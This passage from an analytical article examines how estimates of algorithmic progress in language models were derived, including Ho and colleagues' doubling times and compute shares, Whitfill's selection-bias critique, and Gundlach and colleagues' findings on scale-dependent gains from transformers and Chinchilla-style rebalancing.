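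One chart's legend also swaps the two medians, giving 6.1 months for the pooled formulas and 7.5 for the preferred one. The text and the numerical check both give 6.1 months for the preferred formula.

The 95 percent interval became wider between the preprint and the final version. The main interval, which was 4.5 to 14.3 months in the preprint and 3.3 to 11.3 months in the final version, became narrower only because the newer one covers 90 percent of the refits instead of 95 percent.

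#### Corrected data

One of the two reasons Ho and colleagues give for the changes is that they rechecked the data and fixed errors. This shortened the doubling time, as the published constants show. In the preprint, the exponents were 0.068 for size and 0.040 for data, and the year effects were 0.004 and 0.036. These values give a doubling time of 8.7 months.

Changing only the data exponent, from 0.040 to 0.030, brings this down to 6.6 months, the same as in the final version. Doubling the training text lowers the data term by 2.7 percent under the old exponent and by 2.1 percent under the new one, and this small difference raises the estimated rate of progress by about a third.

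#### A new way of pooling

The other reason is that they changed how they combined formulas. For the preprint, they pooled the refits from the ten versions with the lowest errors. The preprint's error table shows that these ten versions used only five structures, some repeated with different penalties. Near-copies of one formula give similar estimates, which makes the pooled interval too narrow.

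The final version pools thirteen structures, each with its best penalty. This better represents the disagreement between structures, but it gives those that predict poorly the same weight as those that predict well. The pooled interval therefore describes the spread among the structures tried and doesn't give the probability that the true rate lies within it.

The limits are also somewhat noisy because, with 100 refits of a formula, each end of a 90 percent interval depends on about five extreme results, and each end of a 95 percent interval on two or three. This may be why the paper gives the lower 95 percent limit for the preferred formula as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another.

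#### Which interval goes with "eight months"

The headline figure of "approximately every 8 months" stayed the same through these changes, but it refers to a different estimate in each version. The preprint uses the preferred formula's estimate of 8.4 months, with an interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the final version uses the pooled estimate of 7.5 months, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. The preferred formula alone would now give a headline figure of six months.

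The online summary by Ho and colleagues still gives the older interval for the eight-month figure, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the figure without an interval.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Ho restated the result as a threefold gain per year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. These limits match the rounded doubling times of 2 to 22 months, since doubling every two months is a 64-fold gain per year. The unrounded 1.7 months would give an upper limit of about 130-fold, roughly twice as high.

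This uncertainty carries over to compute's share of progress. If training compute doubled every six months, compute's log share could be anywhere from 22 to 79 percent, based on the pooled 90 percent interval alone.

### A bias that resampling can't reveal

None of these intervals accounts for the selection bias Whitfill described, in which laboratories choose their budgets after seeing how good their methods are. A bootstrap resamples the same models, so any link between budgets and the quality of methods carries over into the resamples.

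Whitfill derived the size of the bias for the simplified case with only a data term. In plainer notation, the result is:

bias in the yearly rate = −(r + g) × c / (V + c)

Here r is the true yearly rate of algorithmic progress and g is the yearly growth of training data, both in natural-log units. The covariance c measures how strongly larger amounts of data go together with better methods. V is the variation in the amount of data after removing its trend over time. The formula holds as long as V + c is positive.

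The tendency of newer models to be larger can make this bias worse. If dataset sizes follow the calendar closely, V is small, so even a weak link between data and quality causes a large error. Suppose the true doubling time is 6.6 months and training data doubles every year. The fit would give 8.9 months if c is a fifth of V, and 4.8 months if c is the same size but negative.

Ho accepted the criticism in the newsletter and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that efficiency grew several-fold a year, partly because studies with different methods find similar rates. This is limited reassurance, since Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate based on published models instead of experiments. (Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, which according to Ho changed the numbers very little.)

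### Tracking compute at a fixed perplexity

Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't need the scaling law. They chose a reference model, picked models with about the same perplexity, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their training compute over time. The slope of the line gives the halving time.

For Megatron-LM, a large transformer that Nvidia released in 2019, the compute needed halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a 2021 transformer with a new way of representing word positions, it halved every 16.6 months. These rates correspond to efficiency gains of about 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year, much smaller than the 3.9-fold gain estimated with the preferred formula.

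Ho and colleagues point out that both results lie within the pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, and cite the check as support for their main findings. But that interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible rate, and both results lie outside the preferred formula's 90 percent interval, which ends at 11.3 months.

The check has serious weaknesses. The charts name only seven models for Megatron-LM and six for ALiBi, and three appear in both, so the two results aren't independent. The stated loss ranges don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the shared models. The range for ALiBi, 1.18 to 1.34, would mean perplexities below 4, better than Llama-2-13B achieves on WikiText-2, so it is probably a misprint. The accompanying text gives savings of 5-fold to 100-fold "per year". That would mean a halving time of 5.2 months or less, which contradicts the charts.

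The choice of reference model also matters, as it did for image classifiers. In the preprint, the same check gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021. The final version drops GPT-2 and Gopher, the two references that gave fast progress, and adds ALiBi, without explaining the change. With all the original references, the check's results would look much closer to those of the preferred formula.

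The slower rates in the direct check don't seem to result from the later period it covers, roughly 2019 to 2023. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by letting the doubling time in their formula shift once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, clearly for 2017 but only slightly for the other years. The test is too weak to establish a speed-up, but it shows no sign of the slowdown that would be needed to reconcile the direct check with the formula.

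## Turning a rate into a share: where "two-thirds" and "60 to 95 percent" come from

The two most quoted shares from the language-model study come from different calculations. "Two-thirds" is a log share, which divides the growth in effective compute from 2014 to 2023 between physical compute and algorithms. "60 to 95 percent" is a range of Shapley shares, each of which divides up the fall in perplexity from one named model to another.

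### From 7.5 months to "slightly under two-thirds"

Ho and colleagues started the log-share calculation in 2014, the year of the earliest model in their sample with known training compute. Nine years is 108 months, so a doubling time of 7.5 months means that efficiency doubled 14.4 times:

2^(108/7.5) = 2^14.4 ≈ 22,000

On this estimate, algorithmic progress over the nine years improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The researchers put the growth in physical compute at about a million-fold, based on Sevilla and colleagues' finding that training compute doubled roughly every six months. Multiplying the two gives 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. The researchers attributed "slightly under two-thirds" of it to physical compute.

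But million-fold growth is 19.9 doublings, which gives compute a log share of 19.9/(19.9 + 14.4), or 58 percent. The chart that accompanies the calculation instead shows physical compute growing 17-million-fold. That is 24 doublings and gives 62.5 percent, which fits the wording better. Taking the six-month doubling time literally instead gives 18 doublings in nine years.

| Growth in physical compute, 2014–2023 | Doublings | Growth in effective compute | Compute's log share |
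|---|---|---|---|
| 17-million-fold (chart) | 24.0 | 360-billion-fold | 62.5% |
| 1-million-fold (text) | 19.9 | 22-billion-fold | 58% |
| 262,000-fold (nine years of six-month doublings) | 18.0 | 5.7-billion-fold | 56% |

So the 22-billion-fold growth and the share of almost two-thirds depend on different values for compute, even though they appear in the same sentence of the paper. In its online summary, Epoch AI says algorithms contributed "roughly half as much" as compute, and a ratio of exactly half would make compute's share two-thirds. The ratio is 0.6 with the chart's figure and 0.72 with the text's, so "two-thirds" rounds compute's share up.

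### Which figure for compute growth is right

Ho and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two figures. A million is almost exactly 20 doublings, so the text's figure may come from counting ten years of six-month doublings instead of nine.

The chart's figure is 64 times larger than nine years of six-month doublings would give. The researchers describe the chart as showing a sharp rise in compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues found that from late 2015, some companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the existing trend. The 64-fold step falls within that range, so it may represent the move from ordinary research budgets to those of large companies. This is an inference from the numbers, but it would explain why the chart shows much faster growth than the text.

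A comparison of a typical language model of 2014 with one of the largest models of 2023 should include such a step, but a comparison of typical models over time, or of the largest models at both dates, should include less of it or none.

Other estimates of compute growth support the smaller figures. Growth of 17-million-fold in nine years means compute grew 6.3-fold a year, or doubled every 4.5 months. For all notable systems from 2012 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues give a doubling time of 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. Over nine years, that interval implies growth of 71,000-fold to 4.3-million-fold. Their online summary now refers readers to a newer estimate for the largest models of four- to fivefold growth a year, or 262,000-fold to 2-million-fold over nine years.

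Two well-known language systems allow a rough check. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a fifth of that for a single network. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, has 540 billion parameters, and Ho and colleagues put its training text at 1.44 tokens per parameter. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM. Compute grew by a factor of 63,000 to 310,000 in about seven and a half years, doubling every 5.0 to 5.7 months.

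At that pace, and with algorithmic efficiency doubling every 7.5 months, compute's log share is 57 to 60 percent. "Slightly under 60 percent" would therefore describe the central estimate better than "two-thirds".

### How uncertain the log share is

Ho and colleagues published intervals for the doubling time but not for the share. The shares in the next table are new calculations from their published doubling times and don't appear in the paper. Each column uses one of the three values for compute growth given above.

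| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Which estimate | Share if compute grew 17-million-fold | Share if compute grew 1-million-fold | Share if compute grew 262,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Pooled, lower limit | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| 3.3 months | Preferred formula, lower limit | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| 6.1 months | Preferred formula, median | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| 7.5 months | Pooled, median | 62.5% | 58% | 56% |
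| 11.3 months | Preferred formula, upper limit | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| 22.5 months | Pooled, upper limit | 83% | 81% | 79% |

With the chart's 17-million-fold growth, the pooled 90 percent interval puts compute's share between 27 and 83 percent. With the preferred formula, the range is 42 to 72 percent. Both ranges include an even split, so the log share alone doesn't establish that compute contributed more than algorithms.

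Compute contributed more than half only if algorithmic efficiency took longer to double than compute did, which is 4.5 months with the chart's growth and six months with the standard trend. Compute's share would be exactly two-thirds if algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months in the first case, or every twelve months in the second.

The lowest compute shares in these ranges deserve less weight than the highest, because they come from implausibly short doubling times. A share of 27 percent is much harder to believe than one of 83 percent, even though both come from the same interval.

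Uncertainty about compute growth matters less. If the algorithmic doubling time stays at 7.5 months and the compute trend varies across its interval, the share ranges only from 53 to 60 percent. None of these ranges accounts for the selection bias that Whitfill described.

### Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving

The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues warn that they see no gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold gain, in their data. They add that such a gain would be hard to observe, because early researchers probably didn't train language models with very large amounts of compute.

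About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range of only 25,000-fold. A 22,000-fold saving would be visible within this range only if a 2014 model near the top had the same perplexity as a 2023 model near the bottom. But Seq2Seq, a prominent 2014 system, used about 1/250 of the compute at the top of the range. Reducing its compute 22,000-fold would leave about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, far less than almost any model in the sample used.

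The lack of an example is therefore not evidence against the estimate, but the data don't confirm it either. The largest saving the researchers report from comparing the compute of real models is about 100-fold. They also chart the combinations of model size and training text that would match GPT-2 or Chinchilla, but only within a factor of 1,000 of the real model's values, because they consider predictions beyond that unreliable.

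They also caution that the benefit of some methods grows or shrinks as compute increases, so a 22,000-fold gain for the field doesn't mean that a tiny model trained with every modern method could match a much larger one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which adds up the effects of individual innovations, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain over the same period. With the chart's growth, using that figure instead of 22,000 raises compute's log share only from 62.5 to 65 percent, because a threefold difference is less than two doublings.

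### The twelve pairs behind "60 to 95 percent"

To calculate the Shapley shares, Ho and colleagues used their preferred formula to predict how much perplexity would fall between pairs of models. They then averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change, as in the vision study.

The pairs combine six models: a recurrent network from 2012 (labelled RNN), an LSTM from 2016, a transformer from 2018, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher. The table gives the final version's shares, rounded to whole percentages. Its last two columns compare the total share for scaling (model size plus training data) in the final version and in the preprint.

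| From | To | Larger model | More data | Algorithms | Scaling, final version | Scaling, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% | 57% | 59% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% | 69% | 67% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-2 | 48% | 20% | 33% | 68% | 75% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% | 76% | 81% |
| RNN (2012) | Gopher | 55% | 24% | 22% | 79% | 78% |
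| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% | 83% | 79% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-2 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 88% | 87% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| LSTM (2016) | Gopher | 69% | 18% | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% | 87% | 87% |

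The range "60 to 95 percent" runs from the lowest row to the highest. It is not a confidence interval around one estimate, and its midpoint, 77.5 percent, has no special meaning. The low end comes from the 2012–2016 pair and the high end from the 2018–2019 pair. Both could be exactly right, because they describe different periods.

The range of 60 to 95 percent for scaling and 5 to 40 percent for algorithms also comes from the preprint, where the lowest scaling share was 59 percent and the highest share for algorithms was 41 percent. After correcting the data, the researchers found 57 and 44 percent for the same pair of models, but they kept the old range. The difference is trivial for most purposes. The corrections changed some other rows more. For the pair from the RNN to GPT-2, the algorithms' share rose from 25 to 33 percent. The three rows that start with the transformer hardly changed.

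The rows from the RNN to GPT-3 or Gopher are the best source for a single figure covering most of the period. In those rows, scaling's share is 76 to 79 percent in the final version and 78 to 81 percent in the preprint. The sample runs to 2023, but no row ends later than 2021, so the table doesn't include Chinchilla or other later models.

Before rounding to whole percentages, the three columns of final shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent in eleven of the twelve rows, and to 101.1 percent in the first. Rounding to one decimal place can't produce an excess that large. The table leaves out the share from better use of parameters, which the researchers describe as almost always zero. In rows like the first, that share must be slightly negative, which fits the preferred formula because its year effect for parameters is just below zero.

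#### What "scaling" includes

Ho and colleagues attribute the 60 to 95 percent to "compute scaling", while Epoch AI's summary attributes it to "increased compute and training data". The second wording is safer because the percentage is the sum of two columns, one for larger models (17 to 83 percent) and one for more data (0 to 40 percent).

Adding them makes more sense here than it did for image classifiers. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, training on ten times as many tokens takes ten times as much compute, so a larger dataset usually means a larger training run. Dataset size doesn't exactly match the number of tokens trained on, because the study counts repeated text only once.

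#### Single values without intervals

In the final version, Ho and colleagues note below the table that the Shapley shares use only the central estimates from their preferred formula and are "meant for illustrative purposes only". The preprint has no such note. In both versions, they write that the shares only "weakly" support the conclusion that compute mattered more than algorithms.

People rarely mention these cautions when they quote the range. Its spread of 35 percentage points includes no allowance for uncertainty. Uncertainty in the formula's constants would widen the estimate in every row, and nobody has published by how much.

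### Why scaling gets more credit in the Shapley shares

Over most of the period, scaling accounts for nearly 80 percent of the fall in perplexity but only about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute. An example using the study's published constants shows why the two shares differ.

Suppose a very small network is trained on a very small amount of text from WikiText-103, one of the study's Wikipedia benchmarks. The preferred formula gives it a perplexity of about 107. A later model has 1,000 times as many parameters, 1,000 times as much training text and nine more years of algorithmic progress. The increases in scale are invented, but the formula's constants are real.

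| Changes made to the early model | Predicted perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| Larger model | 36 |
| More text | 71 |
| Nine years of progress | 56 |
| Larger model and more text | 24 |
| Larger model and nine years of progress | 19 |
| More text and nine years of progress | 42 |
| All three | 14 |

On average over the six possible orders, the larger model accounts for 50 percent of the fall, the extra text for 20 percent and algorithmic progress for 30 percent. The Shapley share of scaling (the larger model and extra text together) is therefore 70 percent.

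Compute's log share of the same change is only 55 percent. Compute grew a million-fold, or 19.9 doublings, while nine years of algorithmic progress at the rate the constants imply adds 16.4 doublings.

The gap arises because the log share counts every doubling of effective compute equally, while the Shapley share depends on how far each change lowers perplexity, and one doubling can lower it much more than another. Under the fitted constants, all the progress comes from better use of text, and extra text does little to lower the loss. Nine years of progress is equivalent to about 90,000 times more text but lowers the loss by only 0.64, while making the model 1,000 times larger lowers it by 1.08.

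This also makes the log share more sensitive than the Shapley share to the uncertain split between better use of text and better use of parameters. If the split is about even, compute's log share in the example rises from 55 to 65 percent, while scaling's Shapley share falls only from 70 to 68 percent.

The Shapley share is more stable in this respect because the split hardly changes the predicted perplexities. The log share converts the same fall in loss into doublings, so it depends heavily on which small exponent the conversion uses. But the Shapley share depends on perplexity, so the same two models could give a different share on a test of reasoning or programming.

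### Why the algorithms' share falls with later starting models

The algorithms' share depends strongly on where the comparison starts. The share averages 26 percent when the 2012 RNN is compared with GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, 12 percent when the starting point is the 2016 LSTM, and 8 percent when it is the 2018 transformer. The vision study found a similar decline.

The algorithms' share doesn't always fall. Measured from the transformer, it rises from 5 percent for GPT-2 to 7 percent for GPT-3 and 13 percent for Gopher. A later end date gives algorithms more time to improve, and their share goes up if models don't grow fast enough to offset that improvement.

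Ho and colleagues consider three explanations for the overall decline. Developers may have begun to increase compute faster, while algorithms improved at the same pace as before. The transformer may have been an unusually important invention, followed by less significant ones. Or innovation may have slowed generally.

They favour faster growth in compute as the explanation. Besiroglu told MIT CSAIL that algorithms had probably kept improving at a roughly constant rate and only seemed less important because compute had grown so much.

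The table of shares can't distinguish this explanation from the others, because the formula behind it assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Even if the rate of innovation had halved after 2018, the formula would still apply the average rate for the whole period to later models. The decline in the table must therefore come from the sizes of the models and their training texts, and from how the formula combines them.

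The row from the LSTM to the transformer, for example, attributes only 18 percent of the progress to algorithms, even though it spans the best-known change of method in the field. The preferred formula has no term for the type of network, so it assumes two years of average algorithmic progress, as it would for any two models published two years apart.

#### The year-cutoff test

In a separate test, Ho and colleagues let the doubling time change once, at one of five cutoffs between 2016 and 2020. If innovation had slowed, the doubling time should have been longer after the cutoff. It was shorter for all five, though only the 2017 cutoff showed a large difference. They therefore found the transformer and slowdown explanations less convincing than faster growth in compute.

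The 2017 result is weaker evidence against the transformer explanation than it appears. If the transformer brought one large improvement and little followed, that improvement would fall after the start of 2017 and make the later period look faster. The 2020 cutoff is a better test because researchers had been using transformers for more than two years by then. Progress was slightly faster after that cutoff too, but the later group covers only about three years of models.

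The few early models in the sample determine the doubling time before each cutoff, so the test could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

#### Other evidence on the three explanations

Another check on the transformer explanation comes from a variant of the formula in which Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. They estimated that the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the transformer had supplied most of the gains, the remaining year effects should have become much smaller. Instead, their central values imply that efficiency doubled every three to four months apart from the transformer, faster than in the preferred formula. These values are too uncertain to show that other progress was really that fast, but they suggest that the transformer's arrival doesn't explain the whole measured trend. However, a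 term that gives every transformer the same percentage benefit may not capture an advantage that grows with compute.

The evidence that scaling sped up is stronger. Sevilla and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that the growth in language models' parameter counts changed abruptly between 2016 and 2018. The counts began to double every 4 to 8 months, compared with every 18 to 24 months across all types of AI system from 2000 to 2021. The change coincided with the decline in the algorithms' share.

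Ho and colleagues make a similar comparison in a footnote, putting average growth in compute at 9 percent a year between the transformer and GPT-3, and at 2 percent a year between the RNN and GPT-2. These can't be literal growth rates, because compute was at least doubling each year. They may be growth rates for the logarithm of compute. If so, they support faster scaling but don't show how much faster it was.

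Faster scaling is therefore enough to explain the pattern in the Shapley table, and independent evidence supports it. Innovation may also have slowed over the same years, but we can't tell from the table, because a constant-rate formula would produce much the same results whether or not it had.

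## What the algorithmic share contains: methods that need scale, and better data

The fitted formulas treat algorithmic progress as a steady stream of inventions, each saving about the same fraction of compute in small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT released in November 2025, tests this assumption by training models with old and new methods side by side. Most of the improvements they tried save little compute in small models. They estimate that about nine-tenths of the gain at large scale comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

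### Putting old components back

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
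|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm instead of layernorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |
| Newer rule for updating parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.87 (1.67 in the latest version) |

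These gains don't multiply. The researchers also built a "Retro" transformer that combined the old activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted advantage of 3.4 times for the modern design, but the measured advantage was 1.33 times, or 2.7 when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in its own car because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

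Going all the way from an LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at this small scale. For methods that are hard to test in tiny models, the researchers relied on published results. They estimated that mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, gave at most a 2-fold gain. In total, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated.

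### How one invention can look like years of progress

The missing gain could come from methods that save more at larger scale. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the avoidable loss, meaning the part above the floor that no model can beat, follows these two formulas, where C is training compute in FLOP and k is a constant:

old method: avoidable loss = k × (C/10^15)^(−0.06)

new method: avoidable loss = k × (C/10^15)^(−0.09)

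The methods tie at 10^15 FLOP, but the new one improves faster from there.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 10^18 | 10 |
| 10^19 | 10^21 | 100 |
| 10^21 | 10^24 | 1,000 |

If developers adopt the new method and then quadruple their compute every year, its advantage over the old method doubles every year, even though nobody invents anything else. Algorithms seem to improve by 100 percent a year when measured against the old method, but not at all when measured against the new one.

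In a similar example with real designs, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in their compute, which grows over time. The efficiency of these models rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, a growth rate of zero. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the reference method as well as the period.

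### LSTMs and transformers at increasing scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real methods behave like this by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million (up to about 20 million in the latest version of the paper) on the same web text. They took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a curve of the same form as in the example.

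| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 |
| Retro transformer | −0.089 |
| Modern transformer | −0.093 |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4. With the fitted exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

The modern and Retro transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements that separate them as independent of scale. That is a fair approximation, but the small difference between the exponents, taken at face value, would double the benefit of those improvements over an extrapolation from 10^16 to 10^23 FLOP.

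### Rebalancing model size and training text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and they used this rule for Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the benefit of this correction without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is right and calculated how much compute a model proportioned by Hoffmann's rule would need to match one proportioned by Kaplan's.

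| Compute spent under Kaplan's rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.4 |

The rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake until training runs became much larger.

These numbers probably overstate the historical gain, because developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule exactly. For GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule gives roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's law, GPT-3 used about 3 times as much compute as necessary, whereas a model that followed Kaplan's rule would have used about 11 times the necessary amount.

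### How much of the reconstructed gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results along the "compute frontier", a trend line in which the training compute of notable models grows 4.2-fold a year. The last column gives shares of the total efficiency gain, calculated in logarithms.

| Version and reference point | Total gain over an LSTM | Part from the two scale-dependent changes |
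|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | 6,930-fold | 89% |
| First version, 2025 (2 × 10^23 FLOP) | 21,400-fold | 91% |
| Latest version, 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | 3,360-fold | 88% |

In the 2025 row, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and rebalancing for nearly 10. The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, still gives the 6,930-fold gain and "close to 90%". The percentages are shares of the logarithm of the gain. In the first row, the two changes together give a 2,700-fold gain, which is 89 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale but 39 percent of 6,930 itself.

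The researchers' 6,930-fold gain covers the eleven years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers the nine years from 2014, so the roughly threefold gap the researchers report understates the difference. Over eleven years, the yearly rate of 2.83-fold that they quote for Ho and colleagues would give a gain of about 90,000-fold, which is about 13 times their own total. Better data and untested methods could therefore account for much more of the gain than the threefold gap suggests.

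### Why Ho and colleagues found smaller gains for the same two changes

Ho and colleagues had estimated both changes themselves. They put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5, for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits them with a 60-fold gain. That number seems to come from the 61-fold saving in translation measured by Hernandez and Brown, which Ho and colleagues only quote.)

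Ho and colleagues' formula lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage, about 5.4 percent, so the estimated gain grows little with scale. It is 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6 with a thousand times more compute. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, the same increase in compute would raise the gain about 15-fold. Later transformers were also larger, so a benefit that grows with size can appear in Ho and colleagues' formula as one that grows with the date.

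The comparisons differ in other ways too. Ho and colleagues compared published transformers with a mixture of older and newer alternatives, which their developers had tuned. Gundlach and colleagues compared their transformers with one plain type of LSTM, and every model saw only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers make better use of long contexts, so the 128-token limit could understate their advantage even in small models.

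The preprint by Ho and colleagues estimates the gain from rebalancing at 2 to 4 times for the largest models of the time. The final version lowers this to between 1.25 times for models of GPT-2's size and 1.6 times for models of PaLM's size. Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss that Kaplan's formula predicts for a given budget and calculated the compute needed to reach it under Hoffmann's formula, so their result compares predictions from two different experiments. Gundlach and colleagues judged both ways of splitting the budget by one formula, which better measures the compute wasted by following the wrong rule. The threefold excess for GPT-3 suggests that the preprint's range is closer to what developers gained than either 1.6 or nearly 10.

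### Which methods need large models?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already sorted methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent advances, to learn whether language models could keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They classed transformers, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention as compute-independent. FlashAttention fits poorly into a measure based on FLOP, though, because it makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

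They used published translation results to estimate the transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50. The low end compares a base transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP with an older system that needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The high end compares a larger transformer with an ensemble of several networks. Using an ensemble for comparison inflates the gain, as in Hernandez and Brown's translation example.

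They then tested some of the methods in nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. Compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5. Compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. This improvement with size fits the classification, but no compute-dependent method showed a clear saving at either size, so the tests don't measure how large the benefit becomes at greater scale.

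Mixture-of-experts designs are the main point of disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues assume no more than 2-fold at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies with estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. If they are right about this growth, the share of the reconstructed progress that depends on scale is even higher than 88 to 91 percent.

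### Limits of extrapolating from small runs

The LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the reference point for 2025 is about two million times higher. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale, so the 21,400-fold gain is a comparison with a hypothetical model, like the vision study's 2012 image classifiers with 2022 compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how their estimate changes if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than they measured. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central value of 3,360-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012, with compute doubling every six months, compute's log share is 71 percent at the lowest gain and 59 percent at the highest, so the share is fairly stable even though the gain varies 74-fold. In every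 case, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

Setting the floor at 1.9 matters much less, and the fitted curves match the data closely. But a close fit in small models doesn't prove that the same curves continue at larger scale. LSTMs might level off, which would make the transformer's advantage greater, or better settings might make them improve faster with scale. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and couldn't run an extensive search for the best settings at every size. They cite SGD as a warning, because researchers long thought it much worse than Adam for training transformers, until suitable settings nearly closed the gap.

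Earlier evidence on scaling exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study that found transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, and another that found little difference between transformers and mixed LSTM–transformer designs. The growing advantage they measured in small models is well supported, but its size at 10^23 FLOP is much less certain.

The NanoGPT speedrun contest provides a partial check on the reconstruction. Participants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on a fixed dataset. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), calculated that the compute needed to train such models fell 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The reconstruction gives almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with 10^18 FLOP from 2012 to 2023.

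The match is weaker than it looks, because only the earlier period includes the switch to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the reconstruction gives a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks the reconstruction probably misses some innovations, though some speedrun tricks may work only in small models.

### Better data inside the algorithmic share

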